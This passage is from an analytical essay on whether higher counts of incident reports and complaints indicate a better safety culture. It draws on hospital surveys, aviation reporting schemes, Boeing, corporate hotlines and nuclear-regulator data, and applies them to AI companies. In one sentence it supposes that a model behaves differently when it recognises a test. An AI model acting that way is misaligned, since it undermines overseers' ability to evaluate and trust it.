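Neither argument is decisive. Fewer injuries and falls suggest that a good culture reduces N, which is consistent with the prediction. The managers' ratings are also not independent of the reports. A manager who reads twenty error reports in six months may think worse of her unit than one who reads three, even if the second unit's nurses are hiding most of their mistakes. Vogus and Sutcliffe warn that incident systems captured only 5–15% of medication errors in earlier work, so a small change in candour could easily affect the number of reports more than a real change in safety would.

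The disagreement affects how researchers check the surveys. In a companion paper, Vogus and Sutcliffe tested their safety organizing scale on 1,685 nurses in 125 units, and treated fewer reported medication errors as evidence that the scale measured something useful for safety. Hutchinson and colleagues instead treated more reports as a sign of a more positive culture. Researchers could therefore cite either more reports or fewer as evidence that a culture survey is valid.

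In *Moderating Effects of Learning Climate on the Impact of RN Staffing*, Chang and Mark (2011) studied 279 nursing units in 146 randomly selected American hospitals. They examined whether a unit's learning climate, roughly how well it learns from errors, changes the effect of staffing and working conditions on medication errors. According to a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), they found evidence of a "complex relationship". This is hard to count as evidence for or against the idea that healthier cultures produce more reports, but it suggests that the effect of culture may depend on who works in a unit and under what conditions.

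### What staff remember and what they believe

Many other studies use AHRQ's Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, which hospitals in several countries have adopted. Staff answer questions about teamwork, management, staffing and other matters. They also say how often staff in their unit report various kinds of mistake, and how many reports they have filed themselves in the past 12 months. Both measures of reporting therefore come from staff's own answers rather than from counts in an incident system.

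The answers to these two questions can lead to different conclusions. In *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals*, El-Jardali, Dimassi and colleagues (2011) analysed responses from 6,807 staff at 68 Lebanese hospitals. All ten other parts of the survey correlated positively with how often people thought mistakes were reported. The correlations ranged from 0.11 for staffing to 0.38 for feedback and communication about errors.

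Most of these relationships disappeared when the outcome was the number of reports that people remembered filing. In a model that included all ten parts, only feedback had a significant positive effect. Each extra point on feedback raised the odds of being in a higher reporting category by 17%. Better handoffs between shifts and units went with fewer reports, lowering those odds by 21%. The other eight parts, including management support and a non-punitive response to error, had no significant effect. About 60% of respondents had filed no reports in the past year, so there wasn't much variation to explain.

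The hospitals' quality and safety staff were more likely than nurses to have filed many reports, with 30% saying they had filed more than five. Yet they gave lower ratings than nurses for how often staff report mistakes. Their job involves handling incident reports, so they probably have a better idea of how many are missing. If so, high ratings from other staff may partly reflect not knowing how many mistakes go unreported.

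Surveys of this kind agree fairly well that people report more where they hear what became of earlier reports. Using AHRQ's American database, Richter, McAlearney and Pennell found in *Evaluating the effect of safety culture on error reporting* that feedback and organisational learning were most closely associated with a belief that reporting was frequent. Among 223,412 staff at 967 American hospitals, feedback about errors was also the best predictor of perceived reporting, whether the mistakes were caught in time, could not have caused harm, or could have but didn't.

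The evidence about punishment is less consistent. A non-punitive response to error was a statistically significant predictor in the 967 hospitals, although with so many respondents even a tiny effect would be. *Patient safety culture in a large teaching hospital in Riyadh* found that a one-point rise in feedback was associated with a 0.43-point rise in perceived reporting, while a non-punitive response had essentially no effect (−0.02). In the English results, punishment was associated with fewer reports, but fair treatment made no significant difference. Fear may still matter a great deal, because staff who are frightened of their managers may also be unwilling to say so in a survey, which would hide the effect. But these studies suggest that an organisation shouldn't expect a large increase in reports if all it does is promise not to punish people.

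*Patient Safety Culture and Its Work-Related Predictors Among Hemodialysis Nurses in Jeddah* (Barnawi and Mohd Said, 2026) compared the culture scores given by 400 nurses at four Saudi hospitals with the number of reports they remembered filing. Nurses who had filed no reports had 4.57 times the odds of giving a high culture score, compared with nurses who had filed 21 or more. Such data can easily mislead, although this result looks like good evidence for the rival prediction that healthier cultures produce fewer reports.

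But only eight nurses had filed 21 or more reports, and every comparison in the analysis was with those eight, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1.04 to about 20. Nurses who had filed 11 to 20 reports had higher odds, at 5.64, than those who had filed none. Because the odds don't rise or fall steadily with the number of reports, the results show little except that eight nurses who reported unusually often had a low opinion of their hospitals' safety. Perhaps they filed so many reports because their units were dangerous.

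### The circularity problem

A more basic difficulty with using AHRQ's survey to test the prediction is that its culture score partly measures reporting. *Multilevel psychometric properties of the AHRQ hospital survey on patient safety culture* explains that the survey's 42 questions measure 12 aspects of culture, one of which is how often staff say they report events. If researchers find that hospitals with higher scores have more reports, part of that correlation exists because the survey counts reporting as part of culture.

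The built-in part of the correlation can be substantial. Suppose the overall score is the average of 12 unrelated parts that all vary equally. If one part correlates perfectly with the reporting rate and the other 11 don't correlate with it at all, the overall score will still correlate with the reporting rate at 1/√12, or about 0.29. That is higher than any correlation Howell and colleagues found, but in this example it would provide no evidence about whether teamwork, staffing or management affects reporting. Real surveys are messier, because their parts overlap and staff do not judge reporting perfectly, but a modest correlation may still provide very little evidence about whether those other parts of safety culture affect reporting.

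Leaving out the section on reporting frequency would help, but other sections have a milder version of the same problem. The feedback section measures whether staff hear about changes managers made because of event reports. Staff can't hear about such changes unless somebody files reports, which may be one reason feedback is such a consistent predictor. The openness section measures whether staff speak up when they see something that might harm a patient, which is very close to measuring whether they report it.

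The English studies are less circular in one respect, since the reports come from a national database and the culture scores from a separate survey. But nearly all the questions Howell and colleagues used are about reporting. Seven of the nine concern how the trust treats incidents, reports and the people involved, and the other two are about what staff have seen and reported. None is about whether managers would cancel an operation because a ward was short of staff. The study therefore shows that trusts get somewhat more reports when staff describe them as welcoming reports, which is a much narrower finding than would be needed to support the prediction.

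Having the same person answer both sets of questions can also create a false correlation. Someone who likes her hospital may rate its teamwork, management and reporting highly without much evidence about any of them. Researchers call this common method variance. El-Jardali and colleagues tried to limit it by varying the order of the questions, keeping answers anonymous and telling staff that there was no preferred answer. These steps reduce the pressure to flatter the hospital, but a general good mood can still affect every answer. This could explain why all ten parts of their survey correlated with perceived reporting but few predicted how many reports people remembered filing, which is a more factual question.

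The best evidence would therefore come from studies that measure culture mostly through questions about things other than reporting, and that don't rely on the same people for the number of reports. The studies by Edmondson and by Vogus and Sutcliffe come closest. Edmondson's main ratings covered coaching, direction and relationships, and investigators gathered the error data separately. Vogus and Sutcliffe asked about safety habits and trust, and took their counts from incident systems. Both studies found that staff with a supportive or trusted manager report more. Their findings differ on whether better-functioning units have more errors on record, and neither study had a reliable count of the errors that actually happened.

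Recent reviews have not resolved the disagreement. Vikan, Haugen and colleagues (2023), in *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events*, note that earlier studies differ on how culture scores relate to rates of patient harm. *The Role of Nurse Managers in Promoting Psychological Safety* links a lack of psychological safety with silence, under-reporting and the concealment of errors. But Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological safety and patient safety*, searched eight databases for quantitative studies comparing psychological safety with objective patient safety outcomes and found only nine that qualified.

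There is even less evidence about what happens when an organisation changes its behaviour. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* reviewed 44 studies of how health care organisations treat staff after an incident. None of the studies followed staff over time with the number of incidents or near-misses they actually reported as a main outcome, which would help test whether a supportive response makes staff more willing to report the next incident.

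## What has aviation found?

Most of the hospital studies compare organisations over a single period. In aviation, governments and companies have changed how they treat people who report, and comparing the number of reports before and after gives some idea of the effect. Several things usually changed at once, though, so it is hard to separate the effect of one change from the others.

### Reporting to NASA

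On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control as they approached Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

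The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and punishes pilots who break its rules, started a reporting programme in May 1975. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the agency as recognising that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

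According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter for details. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name to the reporter as proof of filing, and removes everything else that could identify them. If the report describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts whoever can fix it but cannot order them to act.

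The FAA offers limited immunity to pilots who send in reports. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he broke it unintentionally and sent the report within 10 days of the violation or of when he should have known about it. The FAA must also not have found him in violation during the previous five years. The offer doesn't cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a pilot is unqualified.

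These terms give people a selfish reason to report. A pilot who strays into restricted airspace and suspects that a controller noticed can protect his licence by filing a report. He gets no such protection from reporting a hazard that involved no violation. Reports could therefore rise because the FAA had become stricter, even if nobody cared more about safety.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in the whole of 2023. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, an application to continue the programme, uses figures from the first eight months of 2025 to estimate that the system might receive about 126,000 aviation reports a year, of which airlines would forward 107,100 (85%) from their own reporting systems. The total therefore depends heavily on how many airlines share their internal reports, and one large airline could add thousands by joining.

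The number of reports also depends on how much people fly. Reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop is not evidence that safety culture got worse.

NASA argued in its application that removing the protections would cause "a significant loss of safety data". NASA runs the system, so it has an interest in saying this, but something similar had already happened in Denmark.

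### Denmark exposes its reporters, then protects them

In the 1990s, Danish pilots who reported safety problems had no legal protection against prosecution or against publication of their reports. In 1997, freedom of information law forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal the reports' contents. Airlines complained, and accident investigators stopped giving the authority supplementary information. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by the authority's director of quality and analysis.

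Danish flying is unlikely to have become twice as safe in two years, so most of the fall in reports probably came from people keeping quiet. This is a single before-and-after comparison, and the investigators' withdrawal might explain part of the fall if the authority had been counting their information as reports. But this half of the Danish evidence is easier to interpret than the other, because the authority did not introduce or remove a duty to report at the same time.

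In 2000, the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television why controllers weren't reporting. Parliament then voted unanimously for a new law, which took effect in August 2001. It made three changes:

- **Reporting became mandatory.** Pilots, controllers and others who fail to report an incident can be fined.
- **Reports became confidential.** Anyone who breaks the guarantee of confidentiality commits an offence.
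- **Reporting became non-punitive.** Nobody can prosecute or discipline people on the basis of what they report, provided they do so within 72 hours.

The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) adds that employers can still retrain people or remove them from their duties if a report shows they are no longer competent.

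The authority received 3,617 reports in 2002 and an average of about 3,700 a year up to March 2007. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) says pilots' reports of operational problems rose by more than 75%.

In Danish air traffic control, reports of losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, roughly tripled, from 15 in the year before the law to between 40 and 50 in the year after it. The Global Aviation Information Network (GAIN) gives these figures from Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control. By his figures, reports of all kinds rose about 65-fold, from 15 to 980, but the earlier 15 were all losses of separation, so only the threefold rise compares like with like.

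The other 930 or so reports covered different kinds of event. The new rules required controllers to report problems such as failed radios, faulty surveillance equipment and aircraft that deviated from controllers' instructions. Denmark acknowledged that many of the air traffic events were of a type that nobody had reported before.

### Immunity or the duty to report?

The number of reports alone cannot show how much of the increase came from protecting people who report and how much from making reporting mandatory. Naviair also wrote to every controller, held many briefings, let controllers file reports from any computer, and set up a new investigation department that told controllers who filed reports what it had found.

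A controller who reports a failed radio isn't admitting to anything, so immunity gives him little extra reason to report it. The new duty to report, and the list of events that came with it, probably explain most reports of this kind. With a loss of separation, however, the controller may be at fault. According to SKYbrary, fear of punishment had kept people from reporting these events, particularly when they were partly responsible. The threefold rise in reports of lost separation is therefore better evidence that protection works, although the threat of a fine may have contributed to it.

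Much of the reform's effect on pilots' reporting may have been to repair earlier damage. If pilots' reports halved after 1997, as the total did, and stayed at that level until the new law, a 75% rise would have brought them back to only about 88% of the 1996 level. On that assumption, a legal duty, immunity and confidentiality together did little more than restore the voluntary reporting that existed before the authority revealed pilots' reports. This calculation is rough, because the true rise was somewhat above 75% and nobody has shown that pilots' reports followed the total so closely.

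The duty to report and the immunity from punishment also reinforced each other. If a controller causes a near-collision and the pilot reports it, the controller keeps his immunity only if he reports it too. Otherwise he risks both a fine for not reporting and punishment for the error. This pressure is strong because the pilot also knows about the event, and it would be much weaker for an AI researcher whose mistake nobody else is likely to discover.

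These results seem to conflict with the hospital surveys, which found only a weak and inconsistent link between non-punitive treatment and reporting. One explanation is that the Danish protection was much more credible. A hospital manager who promises not to punish anyone can change her mind, whereas in Denmark the law protected the reporter and punished people who broke confidentiality. An AI company's no-retaliation policy would be closer to the hospital manager's promise.

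In Denmark, the number of reports halved after a disclosure and rose after a new law, though neither change required anyone to become more concerned about safety. Two companies with equally conscientious staff could therefore have very different reporting rates if one protected its reporters better. It is reasonable to count this protection as part of a good safety culture when a company chooses to provide it, but less reasonable when a government requires it of every company.

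In autumn 2002, the Danish authority began a campaign about runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. Recorded incursions among private pilots rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and 9 over the next three years. Christensen interpreted this as gradual improvement. The campaign may have made pilots more aware of incursions at first and better at avoiding them later. Pilots might instead have grown tired of reporting, but this is less likely because the total number of reports in Denmark stayed roughly steady over the period.

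### Do airlines with more incidents have fewer deaths?

A comparison of American airlines seems to offer more direct evidence that a high count can be a good sign. In Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang used data from January 1990 to March 1996 to compare how often major US airlines had non-fatal incidents and accidents with how likely their passengers were to die.

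They measured the risk of death as the probability that a passenger who chose one of an airline's flights at random would die on it:

Q = V / N

N is the number of flights. V is the sum, over all flights, of the proportion of passengers killed. A crash that kills every passenger adds 1 to V, and one that kills a fifth of them adds 0.2. A crash therefore doesn't count for more just because the plane was full.

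| Non-fatal events per 100,000 departures | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

All four correlations are negative, so airlines with more non-fatal events tended to have a lower risk of death. The correlations don't establish why, but the safer airlines may have had more open cultures and reported more of what went wrong.

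But if willingness to report produced the pattern, the negative correlation should be strongest for incidents, since an airline's staff can keep quiet about many of them. It should be weak or absent for serious accidents. Accidents are harder to hide because they involve serious injury, death or substantial damage to the aircraft, and the "serious" category also leaves out turbulence, minor accidents in flight and accidents at the gate. Yet the correlation was weakest for incidents and strongest for serious accidents.

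Some of the correlation for serious accidents might come from how they are classified. If a crew gets everyone out of a burning plane alive, the accident counts as non-fatal instead of fatal. An airline that is unusually good at evacuations could therefore have more serious non-fatal accidents and a lower risk of death, whatever its attitude to reporting.

Chance is an even simpler explanation. The comparison covered only airlines with annual revenue above $1 billion. If there were ten of them, a correlation of −0.34 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.80 to +0.37, and a correlation of −0.10 with one from about −0.69 to +0.57, so even the order of the correlations could easily be due to chance.

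Deaths were also too rare to show which airlines were safer. From 1987 to 1996, the long-established national airlines had 15 accidents that killed passengers. USAir accounted for more than half of their total V, but Barnett and Wang calculated an 11% probability that some airline would have at least that large a share even if all were equally safe. USAir's risk was about five times that of the other airlines in this decade, but about a fifth of theirs in the decade before. A lasting difference in safety culture would be unlikely to produce such a reversal.

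Barnett and Wang concluded more narrowly that non-fatal events don't help measure how safe an airline currently is. They also noted that reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled at major US airlines between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while the risk of death fell by two-thirds. Better reporting could have contributed to the increase, but aviation changed in many other ways over the same period. These figures are a good reason not to treat a high count as a sign of danger, but they are very weak evidence that a better culture produces more reports.

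### What airlines learn from near-misses

Reports can prevent accidents only if airlines act on them. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* describes a 2015 study by Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who used airline data from 1990 to 2007. They found that airlines learned from near-misses in recognised categories that were already known to have caused accidents. Managers tended to treat other near-misses as proof that their safeguards worked.

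One of their examples is Southwest Flight 1455, which ran off the end of a runway in Burbank, California, in March 2000 and stopped near a petrol station. The pilots had made a steep, fast approach known as a "slam dunk". Such approaches had worked before, so they seemed normal, even though the runway was short for that type of aircraft.

AI companies will often fail the second condition, because few kinds of AI near-miss have led to a known disaster. If an employee reports that a model behaved differently when it seemed to recognise a test, her managers may find this interesting but do nothing, because such behaviour has never caused an accident.

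Near-misses are hard to interpret even when the count is certain. Madsen and colleagues cite a month of automatic tracking data from four American airports, which recorded every time two aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision, whether or not anyone reported it. Atlanta had 21 of these events and Minneapolis–St Paul had 6. Atlanta might be more dangerous, or its controllers might be better at handling aircraft close together.

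The choice of denominator matters here too. Claims Journal says that near-collisions were 31% more frequent at Atlanta, but its figures give Atlanta a slightly lower rate per 100,000 encounters between aircraft (8.3, compared with 9.3 at Minneapolis–St Paul). With only six events at one of the airports, that difference could easily be chance.

### Boeing after the door-plug accident

Boeing resembles an AI company more than an airline does, because its employees report internally on a product that other people will use. In January 2024, a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, came off a Boeing 737-9 in flight. Reports to Speak Up, Boeing's confidential channel for concerns about safety, quality and compliance, then rose sharply.

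Boeing said in its *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024) that submissions in the first two months of 2024 were more than 500% higher than in the same months of 2023. Its *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) put the increase for all of 2024 at 220%, which brought reports to 3.2 times their 2023 level. Boeing has since said that reporting nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025.

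The increase was therefore more than a brief reaction to the accident. If reports in 2023 were spread evenly over the year, reports in the last ten months of 2024 averaged at most about 2.6 times the 2023 level, well below the sixfold increase in the first two months. But reports rose again in 2025. These percentages do not show how many reports Boeing received, or how many concerned safety rather than quality or compliance.

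Boeing attributes the rise to growing trust. That may be partly true, but several other things happened at about the same time:

- The accident and later incidents drew intense public attention. As Fox Business' *Boeing employees' safety, quality concerns surge dramatically in wake of incidents* (2024) notes, the FAA also ordered Boeing in February to produce a plan for fixing its quality problems.
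- Boeing trained nearly 160,000 employees to identify and report hazards, which could make them notice more problems as well as report more.
- It made Speak Up easier to use and let people track what happened to their reports.
- It stopped assigning reports to the reporter's own manager, which should reduce fear of retaliation.

Employees may also have found more worth reporting. A missing part that seemed minor in 2023 could have looked like a serious hazard after a door plug came off in flight, even if the factory had not changed. In the formula for report counts, the accident could have raised both the noticing share and the reporting share, and the rise cannot show how much each contributed.

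An expert panel reviewing Boeing's safety culture for the FAA published its recommendations only in February 2024, so changes made in response are unlikely to explain most of the extra reports in January and February. The accident, the publicity and Boeing's encouragement to report are more likely causes. The redesigned channel may better explain why reports stayed high later.

A separate survey gives some support to Boeing's interpretation. An outside company surveyed more than 900 Boeing employees who carry out certain checks on the FAA's behalf, and 67% replied. The share who said someone had interfered with their work in the past year fell from 13.9% in 2022 to 12.1% in 2023 and 8.9% in 2024. This suggests conditions improved for one important group. But the improvement began before the accident, and Boeing trained more than 100 times as many people as the survey covered, so the results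 don't show that the whole workforce became more trusting.

The reports would be easier to interpret alongside a count of defects that doesn't depend on employees' willingness to report them. Boeing began unannounced audits at five of its commercial aircraft sites in January 2025, and these could provide such a count if auditors search equally hard each year.

Boeing treats more reports as good news, but the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* described a fall in voluntary reports from its members as an encouraging sign that their safety measures were working. The Foundation also promised to check that people weren't suffering from "reporting fatigue". Its members filed 2,079 reports about 1,458 events that year, so the total could fall by 30% with every event still reported, if people filed only one report about each.

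## Do complaints about an employer's decisions follow the same pattern?

When a pilot reports that he misread a chart, the airline, the regulator and the pilot all want the next crew to avoid the same mistake, and a clearer chart costs little. But an employee of an AI company who reports that a model isn't ready for release is asking management to give up something it wants. The remedy may be to delay the release by a month and lose customers to a competitor.

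The people who made a decision may also judge complaints about it. If they sincerely believe the decision was right, the company will record the complaint as unfounded. An engineer who reports leaked passwords faces less of this risk, because anyone can check whether the passwords leaked.

A formal objection may also mean that ordinary discussion has failed. If an employee tells his manager that a decision is dangerous, and she changes it or gives him a convincing answer, he has no reason to file an objection. Hazards differ because a company that wants to learn from them needs a record even of those that staff fixed immediately.

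Suppose, with invented figures, that staff at each of two companies have 100 serious disagreements with management in a year. At the first company, managers settle 10 by discussion, and staff file formal objections in 18 of the other 90 (20%). At the second, better company, managers settle 80, and staff file formal objections in 12 of the other 20 (60%). Staff at the second company are three times as willing to object formally when a disagreement isn't settled, but the company has a third fewer objections on record.

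The hospital and aviation evidence therefore can't settle whether objections to an employer's decisions follow the same pattern. Corporate hotlines and the complaint channels at nuclear power plants are closer comparisons, because people use them to accuse managers as well as to report faults.

### Hotline reports and lawsuits

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports about matters such as accounting, harassment, theft and workplace safety, made through internal reporting systems at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. According to NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*, the data covered 2004 to 2017 and came from NAVEX, which sells these systems. Stubben and Welch did not see names or the text of individual reports.

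They judged how actively a company used its system by the number of reports, the amount of information in them and how often management reviewed them. They then compared this activity with the company's legal troubles in later years. They summarised an earlier version of the results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). Companies one standard deviation higher in activity had:

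| Period after the reports | Pending lawsuits | Total settlement amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Next year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Next three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

The published paper also links a higher volume of reports to fewer and smaller government fines.

The difference in lawsuits is small. If an average company had 100 pending lawsuits, a company that used its internal reporting system more than about five in six others would have 96 the next year. But the direction of the difference matters more than its size, because companies with more wrongdoing should have both more reports and more lawsuits, which would push the correlation upwards. Stubben and Welch still found a negative correlation. They also found no evidence that companies with more active systems had more external disclosures to regulators. More disclosures would be expected if those companies simply had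 more to complain about.

This doesn't prove that internal reports prevent lawsuits. Measuring lawsuits after the reports makes it less likely that the lawsuits caused the reports, although some pending cases may have begun earlier. But active users also tended to be older and more profitable than other companies, with fewer employees and stronger corporate governance. Researchers can adjust statistically for size or profit, but adjusting for competent and honest management, which could lead to both many hotline reports and few lawsuits, is much harder.

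A hotline might also protect a company in court without fixing the problems employees report. In *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes quotes a lawyer who claims that many employers create hotlines "merely to help insulate themselves from legal liability" and never follow up on complaints. If so, lawsuits could fall while the misconduct continued.

Companies whose accounts showed more signs of "earnings management", meaning that executives adjust the accounts to make profits look better, tended to use their reporting systems less. This result is more relevant to objections than the lawsuits are, because such adjustments are often management's own choice. Stubben and Welch suggest that these companies may not promote their hotlines, or that active hotlines may discourage the practice. Either explanation would support the claim that healthier companies get more reports.

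But most hotline reports are not objections to company strategy. An employee who reports a colleague for stealing laptops is helping management, and even one who reports a bullying supervisor is rarely asking the company to abandon a product. The study is therefore good evidence against treating a busy hotline as a sign of a bad company, but it is only weak evidence about employees who oppose a product launch.

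### How many hotline reports are normal?

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports from 4,052 organisations in 2025. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, a record high, up from 1.57 in each of the two previous years. The middle 80% of organisations received between 0.3 and 13.6 reports per 100 employees. The two imaginary AI companies, with 1 and 10, would both fall within that range.

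Some of this spread comes from differences in what organisations record. The median reporting rate was 2.36 for organisations that logged concerns from every source, including emails and conversations with managers, and 1.06 for those that logged only web and hotline reports. An AI company could double its reporting rate just by recording the concerns its managers already hear.

NAVEX also excludes organisations that received fewer than 10 reports in the year from its benchmark, so an AI company with 200 employees would need at least 5 reports per 100 employees to be included. This probably helps explain why the median was 3.27 reports per 100 employees for organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees but about 1 for larger ones. A small AI company with a typical reporting rate might therefore seem to have unusually few reports when compared with the 3.27 median.

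Health and safety accounted for 6.6% of reports. At the median reporting rate, that is about one such report a year for every 1,000 employees, and those reports usually concern workers' own safety. If AI safety concerns were equally rare on hotlines, outsiders could learn almost nothing from a difference in the number of reports at two companies in a single year.

The median organisation found evidence to support 44% of its reports, but organisations found it for only 16% of retaliation reports. Retaliation may be harder to prove, since a manager can usually give another reason for a dismissal. Employers also have a strong interest in rejecting the accusation. The low figure is consistent with both explanations, and it is a reason employees might expect an internal complaint about management to fail.

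Retaliation reports became more common in 2025. NAVEX treats this as something to watch carefully, but presents the overall rise in reports as a sign of stronger reporting cultures. Both interpretations may be correct, but NAVEX has a commercial interest in the second, because customers who believe more reports are better have a reason to buy a better reporting system.

The share of reports made anonymously might reflect how safe people feel. Safecall (2026), which also runs reporting services, found that 56% of its cases were anonymous, a share 9% higher than in 2019. Growing fear could explain the rise, but so could the move from telephone calls to web forms, since NAVEX found that web reports are more likely to be anonymous.

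NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* says that, according to compliance officers, many leadership teams aim for zero reports. It points out that this goal is easy to achieve if employees don't know about the hotline or don't feel comfortable using it.

### How the nuclear regulator reads complaints

In American nuclear power, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts complaints and can compare its count with the company's own, a comparison that hotline data don't allow. The NRC expects every company it licenses to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", although no regulation requires it. It defines this as a workplace where the company encourages employees to raise safety concerns, reviews those concerns promptly, resolves them according to their importance and tells the person who raised them what happened.

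Workers at nuclear plants normally log faults in the corrective action programme, the plant's system for finding and fixing problems. If they don't want to go through their managers, they can use an employee concerns programme, a separate office that takes concerns confidentially. They can also send the regulator, the NRC, an allegation, which is an unverified claim that something is wrong at a plant. According to the NRC's *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns*, workers should feel free to go to either management or the regulator.

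The NRC has often treated a jump in allegations as a warning that workers are afraid to speak up inside the plant. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2017), a critical review for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes several cases. In July 1997, the NRC told the owner of the Zion plant in Illinois that it had received 27 allegations so far that year, including 15 of harassment or discrimination against workers who had raised concerns. In 2010, it told the owner of the San Onofre plant in California that a significant increase in allegations indicated a growing reluctance to raise concerns. Nearly a quarter of the workers the NRC interviewed there thought managers would retaliate against people who went to the NRC.

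High internal reporting doesn't guarantee a good culture either. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, workers raised problems repeatedly, but managers left many of them unfixed. In 2002, workers discovered that leaking coolant had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor vessel's lid. Management had obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor. A count of the workers' reports would not have shown that managers were failing to act on them, and might have made the plant look healthy.

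### Millstone

The Millstone plant in Connecticut shows what a regulator can learn by comparing internal and external complaints. By the end of March 1996, all three of its reactors were shut down. Investigators concluded that safety problems had built up because workers feared retaliation for reporting them. That October, the NRC ordered the owner to fix its handling of employees' concerns and to hire independent monitors before restarting any reactor.

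Callan (1998), in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, gave the NRC's commissioners both sets of figures:

| Period | Concerns raised with the company | Allegations to the NRC | Allegations per internal concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 96 | 71 | 0.74 |
| 1997 | 199 | 74 | 0.37 |
| January–February 1998 | 47 | 10 | 0.21 |

The number of concerns that people at Millstone took to the company doubled in 1997. Millstone also had more allegations that year than any other American nuclear site, so the allegations alone would not have shown any improvement. Callan reported that NRC staff did not consider the allegations alone a sign of a bad work environment, because management was vigorously encouraging people to speak up and was receiving far more concerns than the regulator.

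The ratio is useful because it can remove the number of underlying problems from the calculation. Suppose workers notice N × d problems, report a share r₁ of them to the company and take a share r₂ to the regulator. Then:

external reports / internal reports = (N × d × r₂) / (N × d × r₁) = r₂ / r₁

Millstone's internal concerns doubled, but allegations barely changed. If concerns had doubled only because the plant had twice as many problems, allegations should also have doubled, to about 147. The more likely explanation is that workers had become more willing to use the company's own channels.

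Other evidence from Millstone fits this. Employees' average rating of their managers' leadership rose from 4.71 in November 1996 to 5.80 a year later, on a scale from 1 to 8. The extra concerns don't seem to have been trivial, since the company substantiated 55% of concerns in each year. The number of substantiated concerns also doubled, from 53 to 109.

But factors other than safety culture could have affected the Millstone figures. The employee concerns programme grew from three or four full-time staff to about 25 by April 1998, so it could handle many more cases. The owner also had to show that employees were willing to raise concerns before it could restart a reactor, which gave it a strong reason to encourage and record them. And the internal figure included complaints about management and sexual harassment as well as nuclear safety. Elsewhere, Callan's paper gives about 14 internal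 concerns a month for 1997, or roughly 170 for the year instead of 199. That would make the ratio 0.44, still well below the 1996 level.

The further fall in early 1998 could easily be chance, because it rests on only 10 allegations. But Travers (1999) reported in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* that allegations had since dropped substantially while employees continued to raise issues internally. So internal reports rose before external ones fell. The NRC received only three allegations about the plant in 2020, according to The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021).

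A survey at Millstone shows how easily people can confuse internal and external reporting. In August 1997, the independent monitors announced that 100% of the workers they had interviewed were willing to raise safety concerns. Lochbaum objected that this implied they all felt free to tell their employer. Travers (1997), who ran the NRC's Millstone office, replied that the figure included workers who might go to the regulator instead. The figure could therefore have been 100% even if all the workers distrusted management.

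The ratio also has weaknesses. It is a fair comparison only if people take similar problems to both places, but they may report minor problems such as broken lights to the company and serious ones such as broken reactors to the regulator. A company could also lower its ratio by logging more trivial complaints or by frightening staff out of contacting the regulator. A ratio of zero is therefore not the ideal, and the ratio is meaningful only where employees can safely complain to an outside body that counts the complaints it receives.

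### Formal disagreement inside the regulator

Some of the allegations and internal concerns that workers raise at nuclear plants are clearly objections to management decisions. In 2016, for example, the NRC wrote to the owner of Watts Bar in Tennessee after control room operators alleged that managers were basing decisions on schedules instead of safety. But the totals also include many other kinds of complaint, so they don't show how often workers object to management decisions, or whether they do so more in a good safety culture.

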